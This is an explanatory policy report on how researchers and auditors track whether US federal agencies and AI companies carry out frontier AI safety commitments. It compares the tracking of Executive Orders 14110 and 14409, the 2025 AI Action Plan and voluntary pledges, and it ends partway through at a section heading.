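# Tracking whether governments and companies carry out their frontier AI safety commitments

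## What a safety commitment contains and how its implementation is checked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier while its performance on broad tests of ability is no more than a year behind the best. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build such models have made many public promises about the models' safety. These promises are commitments, whether or not they are legally binding. Checking whether a commitment has been kept is difficult, partly because many of the texts don't specify what keeping it would involve.

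The main instruments, by date:

- **July 2023:** the White House voluntary commitments, which seven AI companies signed at first and nine more later.
- **October 2023:** Executive Order 14110, President Biden's instructions to federal agencies on safe AI.
- **October 2023:** the code of conduct for AI developers from the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, the club of seven rich democracies.
- **From November 2023:** the declarations of the international AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England.
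- **May 2024:** the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit.
- **July 2025:** America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's recommended actions for agencies.
- **July 2025:** the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- **September and December 2025:** two state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.
- **June 2026:** Executive Order 14409, President Trump's order on advanced AI and security.
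- **September 2026:** the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies.

### Six elements

One document usually holds many promises, so checking it starts with dividing it into requirements, each with one actor, one action and, where the text gives one, one deadline. The count depends on how the text is divided, so there is no single correct number. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements in Executive Order 14110, while *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives "over 100" for the same order. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which University of Toronto researchers use to score the promises of G7 and other summits, has the most explicit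 rules for dividing a text. Two different actions joined by "and" generally count as two commitments, while two joined by "or" count as one. A list after "including" does not automatically add commitments, and a sentence in which leaders merely "welcome" something does not count as one.

A requirement should have six elements: who must act, what they must do, which systems it covers, the deadline, what evidence they must show, and what happens if they fail. The table lists these elements for a clause of the 2023 White House commitments ("the pledge") and a provision of Executive Order 14110 ("the order").

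| Element | Pledge: "advancing AI safety research" | Order: guidelines within 270 days |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each company that signed | The Secretary of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| What they do | "Advance" research, with no amount, topic or starting point | Establish guidelines for developing and deploying safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| To which systems | The clause names none | AI systems, with generative AI singled out |
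| By when | No date | 26 July 2024 |
| What evidence | None specified | None specified, but published guidelines are their own evidence |
| What follows failure | Nothing specified | No penalty in the text, though the officials answer to the president |

Anyone can check online whether the order was carried out on time, but the pledge is harder to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric, a fixed list of questions with scoring rules that they applied to every company alike. It turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the clause on safety research, the indicator was whether the company advances AI safety research. That is probably as much as the wording allows, but a firm that publishes the occasional safety paper and one that gives the subject a third of its researchers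 would both get a yes. A yes also doesn't show that the firm does more than it did before it signed. A checkable version, which no company promised, might read: "each company will spend at least a tenth of its research computing on safety work during 2024, and publish an audited figure by March 2025."

Stanford HAI sorted requirements into time-boxed ones, which have a completion date, open-ended ones, which have none, and ongoing ones, which call for regular or continuous action. It found that agencies carried out the time-boxed requirements in earlier executive orders on AI at a considerably higher rate than the others, or at least that outsiders could confirm more of them. The difference may also arise because drafters give dates to the tasks that are easiest to finish and to show. Tasks without dates tend to use verbs such as "consider", "prioritize" and "streamline", which make it hard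 to say what would count as failure.

The systems element can change what a commitment requires. Companies that signed at the White House in July 2023 accepted duties for models more powerful than the industry's current frontier models, such as GPT-4. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House changed the scope for companies that signed in September to models more powerful than the company's own best model. A September signatory could therefore have to run safety tests on a model much weaker than GPT-4, even though the July wording would not have required them.

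### From text to output to outcome

If the guidelines are published on time, they are an output, meaning the direct product of carrying out the requirement. The outcome is the change the requirement was meant to bring about, such as fewer or less severe incidents. The guidelines lead to that outcome only if developers read them and change how they test or release models as a result, and if those changes prevent harm. The requirement can be correctly marked as done even if any of these steps fails.

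The Toronto coders use a version of the same distinction, between a commitment's instrument (the action) and its welfare outcome (the goal). A commitment may contain either or both. They also distinguish orders of compliance. First-order compliance is government action to carry out a promise, and second-order compliance is spontaneous action by non-governmental actors in response to the promise. Third-order compliance concerns whether all this activity helps or harms the results that leaders wanted. The scores that the Global Governance Program publishes are almost entirely about first-order compliance.

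Most trackers stop at outputs because outcomes are harder to check. An output has a date and an author, and is often on a website. Outcomes have many causes and come late relative to the Toronto scoring window, which is about a year, from one summit to the next. Attributing a drop in incidents to a set of guidelines would require knowing how many incidents there were before, how much AI use had grown in the meantime, and what would have happened without the guidelines. Even an output may not result from the commitment. The Toronto rules do not require strict causality between a commitment and the action that satisfies it, so a government can comply by doing what it had already planned.

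The manual proposes estimating impact by multiplying each country's compliance score by the size of its economy. I doubt that this measures outcomes at all. It usefully accounts for the importance of the country that kept a promise, but a country with a large economy can keep a promise that achieves nothing.

### Kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence that someone carried out a requirement is a self-report, followed in order of increasing strength by a public document, interviews with access to internal records, an outside audit, and an inspection with legal powers.

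A self-report is the word of the party that made the promise. A public document is better evidence, even when the same party wrote it, because outsiders can read it, compare it with the promise and consult it again a year later. But it still contains only what its author chose to include. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports, and acknowledge that this lets companies control their own scores.

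Interviews and internal records show how an organisation works in practice, but only if it cooperates. When GAO reviewed the federal government's AI requirements in 2025, officials at the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which both have central roles in federal AI policy, declined to meet its staff. The Office of Science and Technology Policy did send written comments.

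An outside audit adds method and independence. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party work, with deep and secure access to non-public information, that verifies a developer's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 takes from a few weeks to a few months, and gives auditors access to one system and a limited amount of internal information.
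- Level 2 takes months at least, and adds internal safety documents, staff interviews across the company and partial access to the workings of its models.
- Level 3 is a multi-year engagement with full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern.
- Level 4 is continuous verification that could detect a company actively trying to deceive its auditors.

In January 2026 they judged the top two levels of audit not yet feasible. Audits at the lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. An auditor can also assess a company's flagship product correctly without ever seeing a riskier model that the company uses only internally. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits, but their warnings about what audits miss go against that interest.

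Inspectors with legal powers don't need a company's consent. The EU's AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission demand documents and access to general-purpose models, and fine providers that refuse.

This ranking is only a default. Published guidelines are enough to prove that a duty to publish them was met, so an inspector would add nothing. But a public document proves little about whether a company is protecting its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and the company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail.

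### Status codes

A tracker uses the evidence to assign each requirement an implementation status. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) uses three codes. "Implemented" requires sufficient public evidence of full implementation apart from the White House's own fact sheet. "In progress" covers partial completion, ambiguous progress and tasks that need continuing action. "Not verifiably implemented" means that the researchers found no conclusive evidence of full implementation. Stanford HAI's tracker also has separate columns for the status according to the White House, the status according to the responsible agency, and the status that outsiders can verify.

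Those columns can differ. Ninety days into Executive Order 14110, the White House reported that it had completed all 21 requirements that had fallen due. Stanford HAI confirmed that 11 had been implemented, rated eight as in progress and could not verify two. For one of those two, the White House fact sheet said the Department of Transportation had set up a new working group, but the researchers found no other evidence of it. The group may well have existed, so "not verifiable" should not be read as "not done". To mark a requirement "not done", a tracker needs positive evidence, such as an agency's admission or a deadline that passed without the required document.

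Many scoring systems still don't separate a failure to act from a failure to disclose. A zero from Wang and colleagues covers both a company that did nothing and one that did the work but published nothing. The Toronto coders go further and give −1, their mark for failure, when an exhaustive search finds no evidence either way. Scoring this way withholds credit from those who publish nothing and gives them a reason to publish. But it measures what they disclosed rather than what they did, and it penalizes security work most, where secrecy is often legitimate. The HIV Policy Lab's *Codebook*, for scoring countries' health policies, avoids this problem by keeping "Not adopted" separate from "Data not available".

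Other codes record a measure's legal stage rather than whether it has been carried out. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) lists the June 2026 order as "adopted" from the day the president signed it, which doesn't show whether anyone has tested a model.

Percentages need the same care because they depend on who assesses the work and how unfinished work is counted. For the 21 requirements above, the success rate is 100% by the White House's count, 90% if Stanford's "implemented" and "in progress" are combined, and 52% for "implemented" alone. The Toronto scale runs from −1 to +1 and converts to a percentage with zero at the midpoint, so a government that has work in progress on every commitment but has finished none scores 50%.

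A scoring formula can even create an apparent finding. The Global Governance Program reports that G7 members complied at 78% with the strongly worded promises of their 2025 summit and at only 35% with the weakly worded ones, but most of that gap arises because its method halves the scores of weakly worded promises. Before that adjustment, the average across all 20 promises (12 strong and eight weak) was 75%, which implies an average of about 70% for the weak ones ((20 × 75 − 12 × 78) ÷ 8).

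### Legal force

The consequences of failing to meet a commitment depend largely on the kind of instrument that contains it. An executive order is a written directive from the US president, usually to the government's own agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke an order, and Congress can nullify one that rests on delegated power. Executive Order 14110 drew on a statute, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to report on their models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. An agency that had not finished a task by then no longer had a duty to finish it, which makes such tasks awkward for a tracker to classify.

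A political declaration, such as a G7 communiqué, binds governments politically, but no court enforces it. A leader who ignores its promises risks losing credibility with the other leaders and with voters. The Global Governance Program describes the G7 as an informal, "soft law" institution.

A company's voluntary pledge is weaker in one respect, because other signatories often have no regular meeting at which to ask about it. Wang and colleagues note that such pledges carry no penalties and often have no monitoring mechanism, so a company can sign and then do nothing, do only part of the work, or do it in a way outsiders can't confirm. Pledges can be surprisingly durable, though. The White House commitments of 2023 outlasted the executive order because nobody had undone them.

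A statute binds everyone it names, including companies, until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down, and it can provide for fines and inspections. The EU's Code of Practice falls between a pledge and a statute. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act.

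## Executive Order 14110 and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, assigned tasks to more than 50 federal entities. Researchers at Stanford University tracked those tasks line by line, so there is better evidence on this order than on most AI commitments. Only part of the order concerned frontier AI, though. Stanford HAI classed 23 of the 150 requirements (15%) as covering safety standards and evaluations, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Another 21 concerned hiring AI specialists into government, and others dealt with immigration, civil rights, privacy and competition. A success rate for the whole order therefore mostly reflects work unrelated to frontier AI.

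### How Stanford divided the order

The method came from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), in which Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched three older texts for instructions such as "shall publish" or "shall consider" and treated each one as a requirement. For Order 14110, the Stanford team built a public spreadsheet with a row for each requirement. The first columns give the section of the order, the policy area, the responsible official and agency, any supporting agencies and the full wording. The next columns list related laws, any duty to consult the public or publish a report, the type of requirement and the deadline, followed by the three status columns.

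The order set deadlines for 108 of the 150 requirements, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year. Its section on safety set deadlines for 90% of its requirements, the highest share of any section.

The rows cover unequal amounts of work. Stanford HAI put two technical guides and a benchmarking initiative from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into a single row, but gave two closely related reporting duties a row each. Some rows also have more than one responsible agency. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, for example, each had to run a pilot project that used AI to find weaknesses in government software. The researchers were satisfied with Homeland Security's pilot but could not find an official Defense Department statement about its own, so they marked the shared row "in progress", the same code they would give an agency that had barely started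 a task of its own.

The researchers accepted the responsible agency's own announcement as proof of implementation. The column headed "externally verifiable" therefore mostly records whether an outsider can find the agency's documents. This is not independent verification in the strict sense, because the agency still controls the evidence.

Some of the verdicts are generous. Homeland Security had to send the president a report on how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and the researchers accepted its release of selected findings as proof that it had done so. The Labor Department had to publish best practices for employers that covered, among other things, the risk of losing jobs to AI. It published a question-and-answer page that did not mention that risk, and the researchers noted the omission but still marked the requirement "implemented". They also marked an Energy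 Department requirement "implemented" while noting that the work was in progress. Errors like this are unlikely to change the totals much, but the codes are still the researchers' judgements about sometimes vague wording.

### The reporting duty on developers of very large models

The requirement that bore most directly on frontier companies was section 4.2(a)(i). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government if they were developing "dual-use foundation models", or intended to. These are, roughly, general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious security risks. The companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

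- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

The tests were supposed to follow guidance from NIST, which was not due until 26 July 2024, six months after the reporting duty began. Until the guidance appeared, companies had to send the results of any tests they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests would apparently have had no results to send.

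The order set provisional thresholds until the Secretary of Commerce could define which models counted. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A companion requirement covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would reach the threshold for a general model in 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days, but it would take longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

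Two days before the deadline of 28 January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a public event that her department was using the Act to survey companies, which would have to tell it whenever they trained a new large language model and share their safety data. On 29 January the White House announced that the department had compelled developers to report, and the department repeated the announcement on social media. Stanford HAI recorded the requirement as "implemented" according to the White House, "implemented / in progress" according to the department, and "in progress" in its own assessment. It chose "in progress" because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and because full implementation would require the department to keep collecting and evaluating what they sent. By 31 May 2024 the researchers had found no further conclusive evidence.

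The first reason is a lack of disclosure, which the department could have fixed by publishing a list of the companies or even just how many there were. The second comes from the requirement itself. Stanford classed it as time-boxed because it had a 90-day deadline, but the reports were to continue indefinitely. Under the tracker's rules, a task that needs continuing action stays "in progress", so the requirement could probably never have been marked "implemented". On a narrower reading, the secretary only had to impose the duty, and the White House was right to call the job finished. Neither reading establishes whether the companies sent useful reports or whether any official acted on them.

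Section 4.2(c) told the secretary to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large AI models. The department published a draft rule on 29 January 2024, and all three columns list the requirement as "implemented" because the order required only a proposal. Providers would not have to report anything until the department made the rule final. The tracker therefore lists this requirement as complete although it had not yet changed any company's duties, while the requirement listed as incomplete may already have been bringing in safety data.

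### Results at 90 and 180 days

Stanford HAI fully confirmed the completion of 11 of the 21 requirements due at 90 days. The White House claimed to have completed ten others that had no deadline or were not yet due. Stanford HAI confirmed four of these, rated five as in progress and could not verify one. It also found early work on eight requirements that the White House fact sheet did not mention.

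By 180 days after the order, the number of requirements due had risen to 69, and the White House again claimed to have completed all of them. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed 49 (71%), rated 11 (16%) as in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other nine (13%). Across the whole order, it counted 54 requirements as implemented and 25 as in progress.

The share confirmed in full had risen from 52% to 71% in three months. This may be partly because many of the newer requirements called for something an agency could publish, such as the Treasury's report on AI and cybersecurity in banking or Homeland Security's guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. The share that outsiders could not confirm rose only slightly, from 10% to 13%. One of these requirements was a Labor Department report to the president on helping workers displaced by AI, which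 there is little obvious reason to keep secret.

Stanford last updated the statuses on 18 June 2024, about five weeks before an important deadline for frontier safety. NIST's red-teaming guidelines were due on 26 July, as was the Energy Department's plan for tools to test whether AI models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and the tracker has no final status for either. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) lists what the administration reported that day, including new NIST frameworks on the risks of generative AI and larger Energy Department testbeds. The list is evidence that agencies produced work, but Stanford did not compare that work with the order's wording, which it had done for the earlier deadlines.

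The final official claim came on the order's first anniversary, when the White House said that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all" (Axios, *AI executive order hits 1 year mark*, 2024). The Stanford tracker can't be used to check that claim for actions due after mid-June.

### Why GAO found 13 out of 13

GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 13 of the order's requirements in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) and rated all of them as fully implemented by June 2024. GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management and talent across government, and had clear deliverables. All 13 came from the parts of the order on the government's own use of AI, on hiring and on implementation, and none concerned frontier safety.

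Some of the 13 were also easy. One was to establish a White House AI Council, which GAO accepted the administration had done by issuing the order. For two others, officials only had to consider giving AI projects priority for funding and allowing a more flexible type of appointment for AI staff.

Those two cases show why access matters. An outsider can rarely tell whether an agency has considered an option, since the agency may reasonably decide against it and publish nothing. GAO could ask for documents and interview the officials involved. In some respects, though, its evidence was less strict than Stanford's. The documents GAO reviewed included presidential fact sheets, which Stanford would not accept on their own, and GAO relied on officials' word for how often the new council met.

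GAO's ratings also don't account for lateness. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had until January 2024 to issue a framework for prioritizing new technologies in the security approval of cloud services. It issued the final version on 27 June, and GAO rated the requirement as fully implemented. The June date is hard to reconcile with the White House's later claim that agencies had finished everything on schedule, unless an earlier draft counts as completion.

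GAO's 100% and Stanford's 71% are compatible because GAO picked tasks with a recognisable end and had access to the agencies' internal information, whereas Stanford tried to cover every task that was due, using public evidence. The published totals don't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of tasks and how much from access. GAO's score provides no information about the reporting duty for developers.

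### The orders before it

Even Stanford's lower figures were much better than those for earlier federal promises on AI. Lawrence and colleagues examined 45 requirements in three texts from the first Trump administration: a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In late 2022 they could verify about 27% as implemented. Another 16% had missed their deadlines, and the status of the remaining 58% was unclear. (The paper gives the number implemented as 11, but its percentages fit 12, and two column headings in its summary table appear to have changed places.)

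They reached these figures despite giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous. Under the two orders, agencies carried out requirements with deadlines more often than those without, but they met none of the four deadlines in the Act. A report to the president on cloud computing for AI research arrived about 16 months late.

The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that the study's researchers considered likely to be covered, only five had done so, and one of those, the Energy Department, had published a plan with "None" in every section. Agencies also had to list their own uses of AI, but 76% of 220 agencies and sub-agencies had no list of their own and no entry in a parent department's list. Some of them may have had nothing to list, since the rules did not require agencies without AI to say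 so.

Compliance had improved by October 2024. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reports that 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86%) had filed plans for complying with new White House rules on AI or declared that they did not use AI. It compares this with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order, but the two figures cover different groups of agencies. Among all 266 agencies in the study, only 55 had published a plan or a declaration. Many of the plans also lacked detail. Only nine of the 42 agencies that filed one explained how their safeguards for generative AI worked in practice.

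Stanford's researchers attribute the improvement to clearer tasks, stronger White House leadership and public scrutiny, including their own trackers. The last explanation is plausible, but it credits their own work. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had also made AI much more prominent in Washington, and the data cannot separate these causes.

### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended both the instruction to collect reports from developers of very large models and the provisional computing threshold. It did not automatically undo what agencies had already built or published under the order.

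GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced its two 2024 memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI. The new versions put more weight on speed, but agencies must still have a chief AI officer. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot under the order and gives academics access to computing power and data, also continued. It has supported more than 600 research teams, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST to help carry out the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

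The 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA still applies too. It is meant to stop people from buying the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen, and its continuation later mattered for the Action Plan.

The 2019 and 2020 orders also remained in force, even though agencies had carried them out far less thoroughly than Order 14110, which President Trump revoked. How well agencies had implemented an order evidently did not determine whether it lasted. Most surviving parts of Order 14110 had become working programmes, offices, or rules attached to federal funding. A continuing duty such as the developers' reporting was less secure because it depended on the secretary continuing to demand the reports.

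### The Action Plan and its two trackers

Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new plan. The White House released America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, with recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The recommendations are not orders, and most have no deadline. People tracking the plan therefore usually can't check whether an agency finished on time. They have to look for signs of activity and decide how much is enough.

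The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) largely avoided that decision. Its tracker, last updated on 6 November 2025, lists the plan's key provisions and records who is responsible for each, which organisations should support them and what type of action the plan recommends. Readers can use it to find out which agency to ask about a recommendation, but it does not measure progress on implementation.

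The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, counted 103 recommendations in the AI Action Plan and looked for public evidence of progress on each. As of 27 August 2026, 13 months after the plan's release, it found a completed public output for seven, partial implementation for 54 and work in progress on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public evidence.

The White House said the plan contained more than 90 policy actions when it released it. The difference probably comes from how people divide the text, as with the counts of 150 and "over 100" requirements for Order 14110. On biosecurity, for instance, the plan calls for stronger enforcement of DNA screening and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which could be counted as one recommendation or two. The choice affects the results as well as the total, because an agency may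 finish one part and not start the other.

The table shows the Wilson Center's figures beside those for the earlier orders. It combines the Wilson Center's "partially implemented" and "in progress" groups because Stanford's "in progress" code covers both.

| Assessment | Items assessed | Fully done | Partly done or in progress | Not done | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, November 2022 | 45, from two orders and an Act | 12 (27%) | No such code | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |
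| Stanford HAI, Order 14110 at 90 days | 21 due and claimed complete | 11 (52%) | 8 (38%) | No such code | 2 (10%) |
| Stanford HAI, Order 14110 at 180 days | 69 due and claimed complete | 49 (71%) | 11 (16%) | No such code | 9 (13%) |
| GAO, Order 14110 in June 2024 | 13 selected | 13 (100%) | 0 | 0 | No such code |
| Wilson Center, Action Plan in August 2026 | 103, mostly undated | 7 (7%) | 63 (61%) | No such code | 33 (32%) |

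The tenfold gap in the table overstates how much better the Biden administration was at finishing things, because Stanford's percentages cover only work that had fallen due and that the White House had already claimed as complete. This excludes most unfinished tasks. Of all 150 requirements, 36% had been implemented at 180 days. That is still well above the Action Plan's 7%, but no agency could finish many of the plan's recommendations, such as building power lines and data centres, in a year.

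The Wilson Center concludes that most of the recommendations have made progress, which is correct by its own definition because 59% are completed or partly implemented. But it acknowledges that most of the evidence consists of administrative steps such as guidance, requests for information, funding announcements and task forces. Even its highest category requires only a public administrative output. For example, the General Services Administration has set up a system through which agencies can buy AI tools at negotiated prices, but there is limited evidence that agencies now buy better tools. The article is broadly sympathetic to the plan, so its low count of completed items is unlikely to reflect hostility.

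The lack of a "not done" category is a bigger weakness. The plan proposed a financial market for computing power, and the Wilson Center says the federal government has not created one. Because such a recommendation has no deadline, it can remain unfinished indefinitely without counting against anyone.

### Model evaluations and biosecurity screening

Model evaluation has advanced furthest among the plan's frontier-safety items. Wilson Center cites three publications from CAISI: evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyberattack capabilities, made jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. This is good evidence that CAISI evaluates models regularly. All three models come from Chinese companies, though, so the publications don't show what CAISI has found in American ones. A separate order from June 2026 covers testing before release.

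There is also no public record of how other agencies use the findings, for example when they buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure. The Wilson Center suggests that confusion in the AI industry about the value of benchmarks may explain this. That seems too forgiving, because an agency could disclose whether it had consulted an evaluation before buying a model, whatever the industry thinks of benchmarks.

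The outputs on the security of AI systems are at an earlier stage. NIST has published an initial draft that describes threats to AI data centres and offers basic recommendations. Two presidential memoranda directed national-security agencies to speed up their access to advanced models, plan high-security computing and strengthen cloud security. The Wilson Center counts the memoranda among the strongest public evidence in this area, but they are also instructions, so someone would still have to track whether agencies carry them out.

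Biosecurity screening has the weakest public record. The framework that the White House science office published on 29 April 2024, under Order 14110, still applies. The order asked for a framework to "encourage" suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders, and the federal government made compliance a condition of research funding. Scientists who receive federal life-sciences money must buy from suppliers that attest to screening orders, reporting suspicious ones, keeping records and protecting their systems. The rule therefore affects suppliers only through their federally funded customers, and relies on the suppliers' own attestations.

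The Action Plan recommended going further. By August 2026 the Wilson Center had found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement mechanisms the plan had called for, and no system set up by the science office for suppliers to warn each other about fraudulent or malicious customers. The center notes that some of this work may not be public. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for not publishing the details of a customer-warning system, but a much less reasonable one for not publishing an enforcement rule, because suppliers and laboratories would have to know about the rule to follow it.

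### How requirements accumulate

Many other federal AI requirements remained in place after Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025. In July 2025, GAO identified 94 current AI requirements that applied across the federal government or affected all of it. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. None came from the Action Plan, presumably because it makes recommendations rather than setting requirements.

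Several layers of rules have required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. President Trump first required the lists in a 2020 executive order. Congress wrote the same duty into law two years later, when most agencies had still not published a list. Order 14110 then required OMB to issue instructions for compiling them. The duty remained after Order 14110 was revoked because the law and the 2020 order were still in force, so a tracker that followed only Order 14110 would have missed a requirement that agencies still had to meet.

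An agency may also be unable to meet a requirement until another agency has met its own. The AI in Government Act gave OMB until October 2021 to issue guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI, after which each agency had to publish a plan consistent with it. OMB had still not issued the guidance in December 2023, and GAO found that the agencies could not write their plans without it. A tracker that marked each agency as having failed to publish a plan would have been correct, but it would have wrongly implied that the agencies caused the delay.

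GAO's list of 94 duties doesn't show whether agencies have carried them out, but its follow-up on earlier recommendations gives some idea. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies to help them fully meet existing AI requirements. Agencies had implemented four by August 2024. The total was still four in July 2025, and 16 of the 19 agencies had implemented none.

Most of the 94 requirements concern the government's own use of AI, along with research funding, training and procurement. In GAO's summary, the requirements closest to frontier safety are NIST's duties to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to maintain a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The summary includes nothing like Executive Order 14110's requirement that developers report their training runs and test results to the government.

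## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary scheme under which developers may show the government a model before they release it. It did not restore the developers' reporting duty. Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April, prompted the order.

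### What the order says

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long and mostly concerns cyberdefence. Section 3, on frontier models, sets a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks).

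In that time they had to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

- find out whether a model it is building counts as covered;
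- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

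The definition depends on cyber capabilities alone, so the order's wording would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The 30 days are the period before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Many press accounts describe them simply as the period before the model's release. Tom's Hardware reports that a draft the president declined to sign in May had allowed 90 days.

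### The deadlines and their status

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, divides the order into nine tasks. Five were due on 2 July and three on 1 August, and one has no date. The briefing doesn't give the tasks' status. A task marked "undetermined" in the table may have been done.

| Task | Lead | Due | Status | Evidence |
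|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Undetermined | None either way |
| Prioritize defence of War Department systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | Undetermined | None either way |
| Issue directives and guidance on civilian cyberdefence | CISA | 2 July | At least partly implemented | Directive of 10 June |
| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | 2 July | Implemented, possibly late | Public launch on 14 July |
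| Determine whether grants can fund AI tools that find software flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July | Undetermined | None either way |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Undetermined | Only a starting figure |
| Develop classified benchmarks and a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Not verifiable | The tests and threshold are secret |
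| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Implemented | Official statement and an index of withheld records |
| Prioritize prosecution of AI-assisted hacking | Attorney General | None | Ongoing | No end point to check |

Several of the undetermined tasks would be hard to fail. For example, the War Department had to "prioritize" defending its systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", and almost any security measure would meet that requirement. The hiring task is easier to measure. Defense One (2026) reported that the Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme, had hired just ten people by late May, so a current headcount would show whether hiring had grown. However, the order only required wider "pathways" rather than more hires.

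The civilian directive has the clearest date. CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, three weeks early. It tells federal agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and lets them defer less risky ones. According to CyberScoop, CISA said the directive reflected priorities in the order. But a directive that binds only federal agencies can't fully meet the order's other aims, which include wider use of AI-enabled defensive tools and better access to security tools for bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks. Agencies have 180 days to meet the directive's repair deadlines, so its effect could not be judged before 7 December.

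The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. The law firm Steptoe dates the announcement of Gold Eagle to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. In the announcement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in reports but did not say when the Treasury had formed it. The Treasury may have met the deadline and waited to announce the clearinghouse. The White House gave no figures for flaws received or repaired, which would be a first sign of whether Gold Eagle is useful.

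### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

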